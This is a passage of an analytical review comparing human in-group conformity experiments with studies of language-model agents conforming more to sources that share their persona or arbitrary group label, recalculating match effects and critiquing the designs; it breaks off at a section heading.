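The widely quoted figures of 58% and 8% come from the two public conditions. These conditions differ by 50 percentage points, while the private conditions differ by about seven points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

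Soffer and colleagues describe these results as a rise from an identity-neutral baseline of 32% to 58% for the in-group, and a fall to 8% for the out-group. But the design that InThinking describes has no neutral condition. The 32% is the average over all four conditions, 138 conforming answers out of a possible 432, and it is close to Asch's result only because the high and low rates happen to average to a similar number. The experiment is evidence of a large gap between in-group and out-group when people answer aloud, but we can't tell from it how much of that gap comes from people following their own group more and how much from following the other group less.

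The groups were also real student categories rather than minimal groups, and what someone studies can be a sign of competence. Ušto, Drače and Hadžiahmetović (2019), in *Replication of the "Asch Effect" in Bosnia and Herzegovina*, object that the participants may have thought psychology students were better at a psychological task than historians, in which case they were following expertise.

The private answers count against this objection. If participants thought the psychology students had better judgement, they should have relied on it just as much when answering in private, yet most of the difference disappeared. With about a dozen people in each cell, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate private effect, so competence may still have contributed. But it is unlikely to explain a 50-point gap that depends so heavily on an audience.

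Participants conformed more to the psychology students in public than in private, but less to the historians, so speaking aloud did more than add general pressure to agree. Perhaps they didn't want to be seen disagreeing with their own group or giving in to the other one.

Every participant studied psychology, which also limits the comparison with personas. If ancient history students would have followed psychologists more than historians too, the result would be a source effect, unrelated to sharing a group. Measuring a match effect would have required a second set of participants who studied ancient history.

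### Agreement as evidence

Turner and his colleagues explain such results with self-categorisation theory, which they set out in 1987. The theory assumes that people group themselves with different people in different settings. The same woman may think of herself as a psychologist at a conference and as a Scot at a football match. While she thinks of herself as a member of one group, she treats all its members, including herself, as interchangeable for the purpose at hand.

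A person expects people who are like her in the relevant respects to see the same thing when they look at the same thing. If they agree with her, she becomes more confident that her judgement reflects the world and isn't a quirk of her own. If they disagree, one possible explanation is that she has made a mistake. Disagreement with an out-group troubles her less because she can already explain it by the fact that those people are different.

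In self-categorisation theory, people treat agreement within a group as evidence because the group is their own. Ušto and colleagues write that in-group norms make people feel they ought to see, think or act in certain ways, and also indicate which responses are objectively valid. Deutsch and Gerard had treated these as separate kinds of influence, but self-categorisation theory attributes both to shared group membership.

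A test of the categorisation account therefore has to establish why people trust their own group's judgement more, as well as whether they do. They would do so if the theory is right, but also if the category carried information about competence. A psychology student may trust other psychologists because they study perception, which is relevant to the task. Members of Group Blue have no such reason to trust one another's eyesight, so any extra trust would have to come from the shared label.

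Abrams and colleagues' results fit the theory only in part. If people conform to in-group members because those members seem more likely to be right, the in-group's influence should also appear in private answers, but it was small there. Fear of standing out among one's own people explains this pattern more directly, although the theory could also account for it if answering aloud made the groups more prominent in participants' minds.

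### A category with no bearing on eyesight

Ušto and colleagues tried to remove the problem of competence by using ethnicity, which is unrelated to skill at judging lines. Their participants were students in Sarajevo, most of them Bosniaks. Before the line task, the experimenter read out everyone's personal details, emphasizing names and ethnic origin. The same five confederates appeared as Bosniaks in one condition and as Serbs in another. A control group heard nothing about ethnicity.

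Participants adopted the wrong answer in 52% of critical trials when the majority was Bosniak, 35% when ethnicity was not mentioned, and 16% when the majority was Serb. These averages combine participants who resisted throughout with others who always conformed. Nine of the 25 participants facing a Bosniak majority conformed on all twelve critical trials, compared with one of the 30 facing a Serb majority.

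This experiment includes a neutral condition, but participants were not randomly assigned to it. The researchers randomly assigned Bosniak students to the in-group and out-group conditions but systematically placed students of other declared ethnicities in the control group, where only seven of the 21 members were Bosniak. Random assignment therefore supports the comparison between 52% and 16%, but not the comparison of either figure with the control group's 35%.

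Hostility explains the gap better than competence does, since nobody would expect Bosniaks to judge lines better than Serbs. The war of 1992 to 1995 was within living memory, and Ušto and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may have activated negative stereotypes and attitudes. A participant who refuses to side with Serbs because of the war is responding to the category's history, which Tajfel's arbitrary groups were meant to exclude.

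Bond's meta-analysis of 125 experiments with Asch's task also gives reason to doubt that effects this large are typical. Twelve of the experiments used an out-group majority. With other differences between the experiments held constant, an out-group majority lowered the conformity effect by about 0.07 standard deviations, against an average effect of 0.89, and the reduction wasn't significant. This is only moderate evidence against a group effect, because the experiments differed in many ways and most of the comparison cases involved strangers who hadn't been described as an in-group. An earlier analysis by Bond and Smith of nearly the same experiments did find a significant relation. Still, if out-group majorities usually cut conformity as sharply as they did in Sarajevo, the pooled data should show a larger reduction.

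### Arbitrary groups and borrowed answers

Stallen, Smidts and Sanfey (2013), in *Peer influence*, used groups much closer to Tajfel's. They showed people visual illusions and then told every participant that he or she belonged with those who focus on the foreground. Others supposedly focused on the background or fitted neither type.

Participants then lay in a brain scanner and estimated the number of dots on a screen. After each pattern, they saw an earlier participant's estimate, with a coloured cartoon showing that person's group, and then gave their own answer. Their answer matched the estimate in 67.8% of trials when it came from the in-group and 65.4% when it came from an out-group. The 2.4-point difference was statistically significant in the 24 people analysed, but far smaller than the gaps for students and ethnic groups.

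Both percentages overstate conformity. The displayed estimates were always correct, so anyone who counted the dots properly was also recorded as conforming. The researchers didn't collect an answer before showing the estimate, so they can't tell participants who changed their minds from those who counted correctly. The gap between the groups still suggests that the label had some influence, since accurate counting should have raised both percentages equally.

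The group label alone may not have caused the greater conformity, however. Stallen and colleagues promised a prize to the group that performed best, so members of a group had a common interest and perhaps a reason to expect effort from one another. Participants also reported trusting their own group more than the other (4.9 against 4.1 on a seven-point scale). And because every participant was a foreground perceiver, we can't tell from this experiment whether background perceivers would have preferred foreground perceivers too.

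Montrey and Shultz (2021), in *Copy the In-group*, dealt with most of these problems. They randomly assigned adults to one of two colour-coded groups and didn't explain how the groups were formed. The colours varied at random between participants, so a preference for one colour couldn't be mistaken for loyalty to the group.

The participants played a game called "Where's the Rabbit?". In each of 20 rounds, a simulated rabbit sat in one of two nests, and a correct guess earned five points. Between rounds, the rabbit stayed in the same nest 90% of the time. A player could give up two points to consult a machine that had a two-thirds chance of revealing the right nest. Each player could also look at the guesses of three people from an earlier run of the experiment, choosing them from a pool with three members of each group.

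This setup removes several reasons for favouring one's own side:

- The people in the pool had already finished playing, so they couldn't return a favour or notice a snub.
- Both groups had access to the same kind of information, so neither was the better guide.
- Players earned points for their own guesses, and the game never ranked the groups against each other.

Of the agreements between a player's guess and one they had looked at, 62% were with the in-group. Before the game, 72% of players rated the groups equally reliable and only 17% rated their own as more reliable. This bias toward the in-group also appeared among players who denied that their group was more reliable. In a second experiment, with 216 players in the analysis, it appeared even among those who rated the other group as warmer or more competent.

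Random assignment separates group membership from competence by ensuring that the label carries no real information about skill. The reliability ratings show whether people believe it does anyway. The ratings also seem to count against the version of self-categorisation theory in which people copy their group because they consciously think it more accurate.

However, much of the bias came from whom the players chose to look at. They picked in-group members 61% of the time. A player who did this and gave every guess equal weight would also have about 61% of their agreements come from the in-group, which is close to the figure Montrey and Shultz observed. They report that some bias remained after they controlled for attention and for beliefs about the groups, but it was probably small. Only this remaining bias has a counterpart in the persona trial with the engineer, the data scientist and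 the artist, because the receiver there is always shown both answers.

The second experiment also varied how many people a player could look at. The in-group's share of agreements fell from 71% with one person to 56% with four. Montrey and Shultz conclude that people rely on their group more when information is scarce. Part of the decline may come from the experiment's design, though, because the pool held only three in-group members, so anyone looking at four people had to include an outsider.

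Copying their own group also did not make the players' answers worse, since the other group was no more accurate. Someone who considers two sources equally good can reasonably use a shared colour to break the tie. To test whether people will accept worse answers for the sake of their group, an experimenter has to make the other source more accurate.

### When the other side is better

In *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019), participants learned about other people's political views and how well those people sorted shapes, a task unrelated to politics. Participants could then choose whom to consult about the shapes.

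People turned to those who shared their politics for help with sorting shapes, even when others were more accurate, and were influenced more by the answers of those who shared their politics. They also believed that politically like-minded people were better at the task. Pacific Standard's *How Political Polarization Breeds Ignorance* reports that a follow-up with 101 participants found the same, and quotes the co-author Tali Sharot as saying that this misjudgement drove the choice of adviser.

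Marks and colleagues gave participants evidence of each person's skill, so a preference for a less accurate ally can't be a sensible response to competence. The preference seems to have come from a mistaken belief about competence, whereas Montrey and Shultz found that beliefs about the groups had little effect on copying. This difference may be due to what people shared. People who think their own political opinions are sensible have some reason, though a poor one, to think well of the general judgement of those who share them. A randomly assigned colour gives them much less reason to do so. The experiment by Marks and colleagues therefore separates the effect of similarity from that of actual skill, but it doesn't show that a category by itself would have the same effect.

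The choice of an unrelated task is important. In *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople’s judgments of expertise* (2026), people rated experts whose views on abortion they knew. Agreement with the expert counted more than twice as much as whether the expert had a relevant academic background. This result is harder to interpret as loyalty over competence, because someone who is confident about a question can reasonably take what they see as a wrong answer as a sign of poor expertise on that question. That reasoning doesn't justify trusting a political ally about shapes.

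Experiments on young children come closer to testing whether people follow an arbitrary group over a better source. In *Group conquers efficacy* (2019), preschoolers saw members of their own minimal group behave less effectively than outsiders, and they still favoured their own group's behaviour when imitating. However, the training also gave group members shared preferences, so the children could have relied on that similarity as well as on group membership.

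*Group membership biases children's evaluation of evidence* (2025) examined an earlier step, how children weigh the evidence itself. Children aged four to six accepted weaker evidence for their group's belief than against it. In the first of the three studies, the early evidence seemed to favour the in-group's belief, but the evidence as a whole favoured the out-group's. A child who stopped looking early would agree with the in-group without comparing the reliability of its members. Asking people which group they trust more, as Montrey and Shultz did, could miss such a bias.

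## Language-model experiments with matching personas

The claim that agents conform more to agents with the same persona rests mainly on two studies, which give the receiver different tasks. Li and colleagues show the receiver one source with either the same persona or a different one, so it only has to decide whether to change its position. Lei and colleagues show the receiver two sources that disagree, one similar to it and one dissimilar, so it may also have to decide which source to follow.

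### Gender and race personas in pairs

Li and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3 in versions from 2024 or early 2025, so newer models may behave differently. The personas covered five genders (woman, man, trans woman, trans man and non-binary) and four races (White, Black, Asian and Hispanic). In the main comparison of matching and non-matching personas, two agents interacted for one round.

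The agents had one of two tasks. In the problem-solving task, they discussed a question from GPQA, a collection of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. One agent started with the correct answer and the other with a wrong one. Each then read the other's answer and reasoning and could revise its own. In the persuasion task, the receiver started out for or against a claim, such as that police officers should not have to wear body cameras, and the source argued for the opposite side.

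The researchers had the three models write the agents' opening answers in advance and gave the same texts to agents with different personas. Because a "woman" and a "man" present the same argument in these trials, stylistic similarity can't explain why a receiver follows one more than the other. The researchers dropped the GPQA questions that all the models always got right or always got wrong, which left 455. For persuasion, they used 854 claims.

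The researchers also counterbalanced the opening answers. Each persona in a pair started with the correct answer in some trials and the wrong one in others. In the persuasion task, each started on one side of the claims in some trials and on the other side in the rest. Otherwise, a persona could look persuasive just because it had been given the better answers.

The table shows how often the receiver adopted the source's position. "All" is the average over all pairs of personas, and "same" is the average over pairs in which both agents had the same persona.

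| Task | Model | Gender, same | Gender, all | Race, same | Race, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solving | GPT-4o | 86.3% | 85.9% | 86.5% | 84.6% |
| Problem solving | Gemini-1.5-Pro | 56.5% | 56.3% | 58.0% | 60.5% |
| Problem solving | DeepSeek-V3 | 56.9% | 54.7% | 62.6% | 56.9% |
| Persuasion | GPT-4o | 71.8% | 68.1% | 69.8% | 64.0% |
| Persuasion | Gemini-1.5-Pro | 48.8% | 43.5% | 46.0% | 33.7% |
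| Persuasion | DeepSeek-V3 | 79.8% | 72.3% | 79.2% | 75.9% |

Matching pairs conformed more in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was Gemini with race personas in problem solving, where agents of the same race conformed in 58.0% of trials, compared with 60.5% overall.

### Separating a match from a popular source

To isolate the match effect, we need to remove the receiver and source effects. Suppose that the conformity rate for any pair of personas is a simple sum:

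conformity rate = mean + receiver effect + source effect + match effect

The receiver effect depends only on the receiver's persona, and the source effect depends only on the source's persona. The match effect is zero unless the two personas are the same.

Now put the rates in a square table, with a row for each receiver and a column for each source, so that the matching pairs lie on the diagonal. Each persona appears on the diagonal once as a receiver and once as a source. Off the diagonal, each persona also appears equally often in both roles. The two sets of cells therefore have the same mean, the same average receiver effect and the same average source effect, and all three cancel when we subtract:

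match effect = average of the diagonal cells − average of all other cells

If some personas favour their own kind more than others do, this gives the average over personas.

An invented example with two personas shows why this matters:

| | Follows an engineer | Follows an artist |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineer as receiver** | 60% | 40% |
| **Artist as receiver** | 55% | 45% |

The engineer follows another engineer 20 percentage points more often than it follows an artist. Most of that gap reflects a general advantage for engineers, since the artist also follows the engineer more often, by 10 points. On average, the two receivers follow engineers 57.5% of the time and artists 42.5%, so engineers have a 15-point advantage as sources. Receivers follow a source with their own persona 52.5% of the time on average, and one with the other persona 47.5%, so the match effect is 5 points.

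The engineer's 20-point gap is therefore the sum of a 15-point source effect and a 5-point match effect. For the artist, the two effects have opposite signs, which leaves a 10-point preference for engineers. A test with only engineers would show a gap four times as large as the match effect, and a test with only artists would suggest that agents prefer the other group.

This calculation needs the full table, but some of the evidence that Li and colleagues offer for favouritism uses only part of it. In conversations of up to five rounds, White agents were better at persuading other White agents than at persuading Black agents. That comparison keeps the source the same and changes the receiver, so White agents may just be easier to persuade. The same study found that Black agents persuaded White agents more often than White agents persuaded Black agents. This fits that explanation, but it could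 also mean that Black agents are more persuasive.

### How large the match effect is

The averages in the single-round experiment cover every pair, so we can calculate the match effect from them. Li and colleagues compare matching pairs with "all persona pairs". If these include the matching pairs, the comparison understates the effect, because matching pairs make up a fifth of the gender table and a quarter of the race table.

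To correct for this, we can work out what the non-matching pairs must have averaged. For GPT-4o with gender personas in the persuasion task, an overall rate of 68.1% and a same-persona rate of 71.8% imply about 67.2% for the other pairs, so the match effect is about 4.6 points. For Gemini with race personas, the other pairs must have averaged 29.6%, and the match effect is about 16.4 points. The same calculation gives the following match effects, in percentage points:

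| Model | Problem solving, gender | Problem solving, race | Persuasion, gender | Persuasion, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 0.3 | −3.3 | 6.6 | 16.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 9.4 | 4.4 |

If "all" leaves out the matching pairs, the effects are a fifth to a quarter smaller.

I think this is fairly good evidence of a match effect in persuasion, since the effect is positive in all six cases and averages about 8 points. DeepSeek's gender results also support it. Agents with the "man" persona conformed most to partners without a persona, and partners without a persona conformed most to agents with the "woman" persona. If only receiver and source effects mattered, men paired with women should have had the highest conformity rate of any pairing. They conformed in 78.8% of trials, but same-persona pairs averaged 79.8%.

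The evidence from problem solving is much weaker. The average effect is under 2 points, and two of the six effects are half a point or less, which is too small to mean much. Gemini's results also fit the categorisation account poorly. With the same race personas, its match effect was −3.3 points on science questions and 16.4 points on opinions. The negative figure may be noise, but if sharing a race were enough to produce conformity, we should see at least some of it in both tasks.

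It's unclear which difference between the tasks matters. Science questions have correct answers, while many of the claims are matters of opinion. The agents also had to explain their answers to the science questions, but in the single-round persuasion trials the researchers told the receiver to state its position without justifying it. They did this because Gemini and DeepSeek hardly ever changed position in the first round without that instruction. The larger match effects therefore come from a set-up that made the models easier to persuade.

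In problem solving, Gemini's conformity depended more on whether the agents had personas than on whether those personas matched. Gemini conformed in 40.8% of trials when neither agent had a persona, compared with 56.3% overall with gender personas and 60.5% with race personas. A developer worried about Gemini agents adopting one another's mistakes on science questions would therefore learn little from checking whether their personas match.

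In the persuasion trials, Gemini agents conformed 46.0% of the time when they shared a race and about 29.6% when they did not, compared with a baseline of 38.3% when neither agent had a persona. So the gap between same-race and different-race pairs seems to come about equally from agents following their own race more and following other races less. This split is only approximate, because a persona can change how readily an agent conforms to anyone.

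### What the shared persona tells the receiver

The match effect might not come from the shared category, because the persona instruction tells the agent to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities".

Before anyone applied this wording to conformity, *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) used it as one of three ways to assign personas, and tested how 19 personas affected performance on 24 sets of reasoning and knowledge questions. ChatGPT-3.5 scored on average 33% lower with the persona of a physically disabled person than with that of an able-bodied person. When the same model was asked directly whether disability affects mathematical ability, its answer was no. A persona can therefore introduce assumptions about competence even when it has no obvious connection to the task.

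Li and colleagues argue that competence doesn't explain their results, because agents with different personas were about equally accurate when they worked alone. For Gemini, the most and least accurate genders differed by only 2.2 points in accuracy, but by 10.8 points in how often an agent without a persona followed them in problem solving. The argument is weaker for GPT-4o, where genders differed by 5.0 points in accuracy but only 1.3 points in how often others followed them. Solo accuracy also measures how well a persona performs, which may not match how competent a receiver assumes it to be.

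General assumptions about competence are not the main problem for the match effect, though. If every receiver treats women as better at chemistry, this is a source effect and cancels out. A rival explanation must account for both women following women and men following men.

The instruction gives receivers a reason to conform to a source with the same persona. If a receiver has to mirror the knowledge of a Hispanic person, an answer from "the Hispanic" is some evidence of what such a person would answer. A receiver that adopts this answer may only be following its instructions. The source's persona is therefore a kind of task content, because it bears on which answer the receiver is supposed to give, even if it is not evidence of which answer is true.

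This explanation would also fit the larger effect in persuasion. A model may well associate race with opinions on policing, whereas race has no obvious bearing on a problem in organic chemistry. Li and colleagues removed claims that explicitly mention gender or race, but kept claims about police body cameras and whether punishment should fit the criminal. When a Black persona argues for one side of such a claim, a Black receiver may take that position as a hint about how to play its own persona. Nobody seems to have tested this, but an easy test would be to remove the sentence about knowledge and abilities or to choose claims on which the groups have no known differences of opinion.

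Repeated wording could also explain any increase in conformity when personas match. The prompts refer to the other agent by its persona, as in "the woman's answer", so in matching trials the words that define the receiver appear again next to the source's position. The experiment has no condition in which the words repeat but the personas differ, or in which the personas match but the words don't repeat.

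### Personas on a scale of similarity

Lei and colleagues replace fixed categories with degrees of similarity. They start from a public collection of over a million synthetic character descriptions. For each receiver's persona, a model writes six new ones, ranging from "completely unrelated" (a similarity score of 0) to "almost same" (a score of 1) in steps of 0.2. Personas with a score of 0.6 or more count as the in-group, and those with 0.4 or less as the out-group.

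In each trial, the receiver first answers a question alone. It then sees one answer from a similar source and one from a dissimilar source, in random order, and answers again. In the basic version, both sources are wrong but give different answers. The paper measures favouritism with what it calls the Tribe Coefficient:

Tribe Coefficient = rate of adopting the similar source's wrong answer − rate of adopting the dissimilar source's wrong answer

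A coefficient of zero means the receiver follows the similar and dissimilar sources equally often. If it follows the similar source in 40% of trials and the dissimilar one in 15%, the coefficient is 25 percentage points.

The table shows results on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. Qwen3-8B is a small model from Alibaba. The similarity gap is the similar source's similarity score minus the dissimilar source's. At a gap of 0.2, one persona is "somewhat similar" and the other is "somewhat different". At a gap of 1.0, one is "almost same" and the other is "completely unrelated".

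| Similarity gap | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3 | 5.1 | 12.9 | 17.6 | 20.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 9.7 | 16.0 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | −2.7 | 16.1 | 28.9 | 35.5 |

The pattern is similar on the other five question sets for which the paper gives these figures. At the widest gap, the coefficient is positive for all 18 combinations of model and question set, ranging from 10.0 to 48.5 points. At the narrowest gap, six of the 18 coefficients are zero or negative, so sharing a few traits is evidently not enough to produce a reliable preference.

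Some of these figures come from very few trials. The GPQA percentages at the widest gap all correspond to whole numbers of trials out of 23, so GPT-4o's coefficient of 43.5 points reflects a difference of ten trials.

Lei and colleagues write that they analyse only receivers that answered correctly on their own. The number of trials should then differ between models, because the models don't get the same questions right, but the GPQA figures fit the same number of trials for all three. The published results therefore probably include receivers that were wrong from the start, some of which may already have preferred the answer that they later seemed to adopt. Including these receivers makes the overall rates of conformity look higher than they are, but it should not favour either source, because the wrong answers were assigned at random.

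### Choosing between two wrong answers

Lei and colleagues also ran a version with a single source, which more closely matches the original claim that agents change their answers more readily when the source has a similar persona. The receiver sees one wrong answer, from either a similar or a dissimilar source. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-8B adopted the wrong answer in 75.5% of trials when the source was similar and 72.6% when it was dissimilar. This difference of 2.9 points is much smaller than the coefficient of 35.5.

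The comparison is slightly unfair because the single-source figures combine all degrees of similarity, while 35.5 is for the widest gap only. Averaged over the five gaps, Qwen3-8B's coefficient is about 16 points, still more than five times the single-source difference. The contrast is smaller for the other two models. GPT-4o averages about 12 points with two sources and 7.5 with one, and DeepSeek-V3 averages about 10 and 5.4.

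A small preference can decide a choice between two sources without affecting whether the receiver changes its answer. Suppose a receiver gives its own answer 5 points and any source's answer 8 points, plus one extra point if the source is similar. When it is shown only one source, it always switches, because both 8 and 9 are more than 5, so the experimenter finds no difference between similar and dissimilar sources. When it is shown both, the same extra point makes it always pick the similar one, and the Tribe Coefficient is 100.

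Real receivers are less extreme because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the other. But identity can change the outcome only when the decision is close, as it is when two wrong answers are about equally plausible. When Qwen3-8B sees a single source, the decision is often not close, since the model conforms to nearly three-quarters of even the dissimilar sources.

Research on language models as judges of text has found a similar effect. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of answers that followed their instructions equally well but differed in an irrelevant feature, such as how confident they sounded. When the models scored each answer separately, the two scores were the same in 85% to 93% of cases. When the models compared the answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt allowed ties. In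 another test, the researchers added an irrelevant feature to the answer that a model had judged worse. This reversed 35% of the model's direct comparisons but only 9% of the preferences implied by its separate scores.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that two OpenAI models often picked a winner between answers they scored nearly equally. Many of these verdicts changed when the same model judged the same pair again. This instability alone would not produce a positive Tribe Coefficient, because random choices would favour each source equally often. A positive coefficient requires a consistent preference, but that preference can be very small.

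The single-source results therefore better measure how much similarity affects whether an agent gives up its answer. The similar source has the advantage in all 18 combinations of model and question set, by between 2.0 and 11.6 points and by about 5 on average. This effect is larger than the match effect Li and colleagues found in problem solving, but the personas here are full descriptions of a person's work and character, which give the receiver much more information than a gender or race.

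The larger two-source figures still matter in practice, because an agent in a team often reads several conflicting answers, and even a weak preference may then determine which mistake spreads. But these figures don't measure how strongly an agent prefers others with the same persona.

### Similarity or expertise

In the sample prompt, the receiver is a software engineer and the sources are a data scientist and an artist, so the more similar source is also the one with technical training. This would be hard to avoid with an engineer as the receiver, because someone who is "almost the same" as an engineer will usually have technical expertise, and we'd expect less of it in less similar personas. We would therefore see the coefficient rise with the similarity gap whether the engineer favoured people like itself or people who seem good at answering academic questions.

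Testing other receivers would separate the match effect from the effect of the source's expertise. If the receiver were the artist, the similar source would be another artist and the dissimilar one might be the data scientist. In the invented table above, the artist still follows the engineer more, despite the match effect. Lei and colleagues use many different receivers, so some of the expertise effects may cancel out. But they generate similar and dissimilar personas separately for each receiver and don't test every persona in both roles, so there is no square table for calculating the match effect. The Tribe Coefficient could include a source effect if, for example, the model that writes the personas tends to make the "completely unrelated" ones sound less knowledgeable.

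Labels suggesting competence can have effects of this size. Soffer and colleagues labelled a group of sources as "safety-aligned" or not, without telling the receiver whether it was safety-aligned itself. Conformity to the group's wrong answer was 13.3% without labels, 19.6% when the sources were labelled safety-aligned and 6.2% when they were labelled as not safety-aligned. The receiver shared no group with either kind of source, so shared identity can't explain the 13-point difference between the two labels.

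Lei and colleagues offer two findings as evidence that the agents are doing more than relying sensibly on others. The first is that favouritism was stronger in subjects that GPT-4o found harder. Across 57 academic subjects, the model's accuracy when answering alone had a correlation of −0.70 with the Tribe Coefficient. They interpret this as agents falling back on identity when they struggle. But a receiver that doesn't know the answer also has the most reason to look for the source that probably does.

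Favouritism also persisted in a task with no definite right answers, where sources offered information that strengthened or weakened a hypothesis. The paper concludes from this that the bias can't be a rational way of reducing uncertainty. That doesn't follow, because some people are better than others at weighing evidence, even when the evidence doesn't settle the question.

### When one source is right

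In another test, one of the two sources gives the correct answer. The table shows the share of correct final answers on MMLU-Pro at the widest similarity gap.

| Model | Both sources wrong | Only the dissimilar source right | Only the similar source right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 58.0% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.5% | 60.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 49.8% | 86.1% |

A correct answer from a similar source helped all three models a great deal, while one from a dissimilar source helped GPT-4o by only about 5 points and DeepSeek-V3 not at all. But at the narrowest gap, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did about equally well whichever source was right, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better when the dissimilar source was right.

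Lei and colleagues conclude that loyalty to the group overrides accuracy. The agents do lose accuracy, and a developer should worry about a team in which DeepSeek-V3 agents gain nothing from a dissimilar colleague's corrections. But the receiver doesn't know which source is right. In the experiment on politics and sorting shapes, people saw how accurate each person had been before they chose whom to consult. Here the receiver can judge the sources only by their personas, and the researchers decide which source is correct without regard to persona. A receiver that trusted the data scientist purely for its expertise would also do well when the data scientist was right and badly when it was wrong.

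### Hiding the personas

The paper's main evidence that identity causes the bias is a test in which the researchers hide the sources' personas. When the receiver keeps its own persona but reads answers from "Anonymous Agent 1" and "Anonymous Agent 2", the Tribe Coefficient falls close to zero.

The preference for the similar source should disappear when the sources' personas are hidden, because both sources state their answers in the same words and appear in random order, so the receiver can't tell which one is similar to it. The test confirms that the persona descriptions cause the preference. However, hiding them removes the similarity, the expertise and any words shared with the receiver's own persona all at once, so the test can't show which of these mattered.

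The same is true of the most effective of the three remedies that Lei and colleagues tried on GPT-4o. They told the receiver not to let a shared background influence its judgement and to evaluate each answer on its factual correctness, "not on who said it". An agent that follows this instruction will ignore a source's qualifications as well as any background the two share. To find out whether the category matters on its own, an experimenter has to leave it visible but make it uninformative about the source, as studies with arbitrary labels attempt to do.

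## Language-model experiments on conformity under arbitrary labels

Soffer and colleagues use a design close to Tajfel's. They tell a model that it belongs to Group Blue, show it the answers of other Blue or Green participants, and never explain what the colours stand for. If the model follows Blue more than Green, it can't be relying on the participants' jobs or ways of thinking, because the prompt gives no information about either.

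### Blue and Green

The researchers tested 12 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). All are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and are older and weaker than the leading models of 2026. The nine tasks were four sets of school and college science questions, three sets of logic puzzles, the mixed academic questions of MMLU-Pro, and a text version of Asch's task that uses rows of equals signs instead of lines.

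On each trial, the model first answers a question alone. If it is right, it sees the question again in a fresh conversation, followed by the answers of seven other participants. All seven give the same wrong letter, without reasons, in lines such as "Participant 1 (Group Blue): C". The researchers wrote these lines in advance, so no other model takes part. The model's instructions include the sentence "You have been assigned to Group Blue" and explain that the others "belong either to Group Blue or Group Green".

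All seven sources are Blue in the in-group trials and Green in the out-group trials. The identity-neutral trials omit both the assignment and the labels. Every source gives only a letter, in the same format, so stylistic similarity cannot explain differences in conformity between the conditions.

Soffer and colleagues repeated the comparison with two meaningful groupings. In one, they told the model that it was an AI assistant among AI and human participants. In the other, they told it which model family it came from and contrasted that family with GPT models. The table shows how often the receiver switched from its correct answer to the sources' wrong one.

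| Groups | No labels | In-group sources | Out-group sources | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 13.3% | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 points |
| AI and human | 13.3% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 5.6 points |
| Own model family and GPT | 13.3% | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 points |

The meaningless colours produced the largest gap. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 8.5 to 16.0 points, so chance is a poor explanation.

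Receivers follow Green sources less than unlabelled ones, which accounts for about three-quarters of that gap. They also follow Blue sources more than unlabelled ones, but this accounts for only 3.1 points. The confidence interval for this increase is 0.3 to 6.0 points, and the researchers did not correct for their many comparisons. The evidence that receivers follow Blue more than Green is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a shared colour raises conformity above the rate for unlabelled sources.

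The human results appear more balanced. In Sarajevo, conformity was 17 points above the control group's rate with a Bosniak majority and 19 points below it with a Serb majority, though the control group was not randomly assigned. In research on cooperation, the meta-analysis by Balliet, Wu and De Dreu attributed the bias mainly to generosity towards the in-group, the reverse of what these models did.

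We would expect conformity to fall to a rate as low as 4.2% if the receiver gave Green sources little weight, even if it didn't move away from them. The model answers every question in the trials correctly when alone, so a receiver that ignored the sources would have a conformity rate close to zero. Soffer and colleagues call the drop "out-group divergence", which suggests that the receiver moves away from Green, but they concede in a footnote that the model "merely discounts the majority".

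At least one model also departed from the average pattern. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the smallest, conformed in 40.8% of the neutral trials, while no other model exceeded 16.9%. It conformed less under every kind of label than in the neutral trials, including its own group's label. Excluding it raises the average increase for Blue sources from 3.1 to 3.8 points, which implies that its rate fell by about four points when the sources shared its colour.

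### Swapping the colours

A model might favour blue over green whatever its own group, perhaps because many banks and official logos are blue. If every receiver were in Group Blue, this preference would look like in-group favouritism. Soffer and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the receiver in Group Green. Here they pooled all trials instead of averaging over models and tasks, so the rates are slightly lower than those above.

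| | Blue sources | Green sources |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue receiver** | 14.1% | 3.4% |
| **Green receiver** | 2.9% | 14.4% |

These results cover all four pairings of Blue and Green sources and receivers, which most persona experiments do not, so we can calculate the match effect directly. Conformity averages 14.25% in matching pairs and 3.15% in mixed pairs, a difference of 11.1 points. Receivers follow Blue sources 8.5% of the time and Green sources 8.9%. The receiver's own label also changes conformity by less than half a point, and nearly the whole gap is a match effect.

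That is the clearest match effect in the language-model conformity experiments covered so far. The colours carry no information about skill, and any general reputation a colour has would cancel out.

The other two groupings were not tested in both directions. An experiment with a human receiver would not have tested language models. GPT was the contrasting family for every receiver, and the researchers never used a GPT model as the receiver. If all models conformed less to GPT, the result would be the same 9.5-point gap as if each conformed more to its own family. Such a tendency would be surprising, since the GPT models are at least as capable as most of those tested, but the experiment can't exclude it.

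The small effect of a human majority also has two possible explanations. Training may have led the models to give weight to human input, so they would not discount human sources as they usually discount others. Alternatively, the models may treat unlabelled "participants" in a study as people, so the neutral trials would already have a human majority and adding the word "human" should change little. Soffer and colleagues mention both possibilities, but their data can't distinguish between them.

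### One source with the right answer

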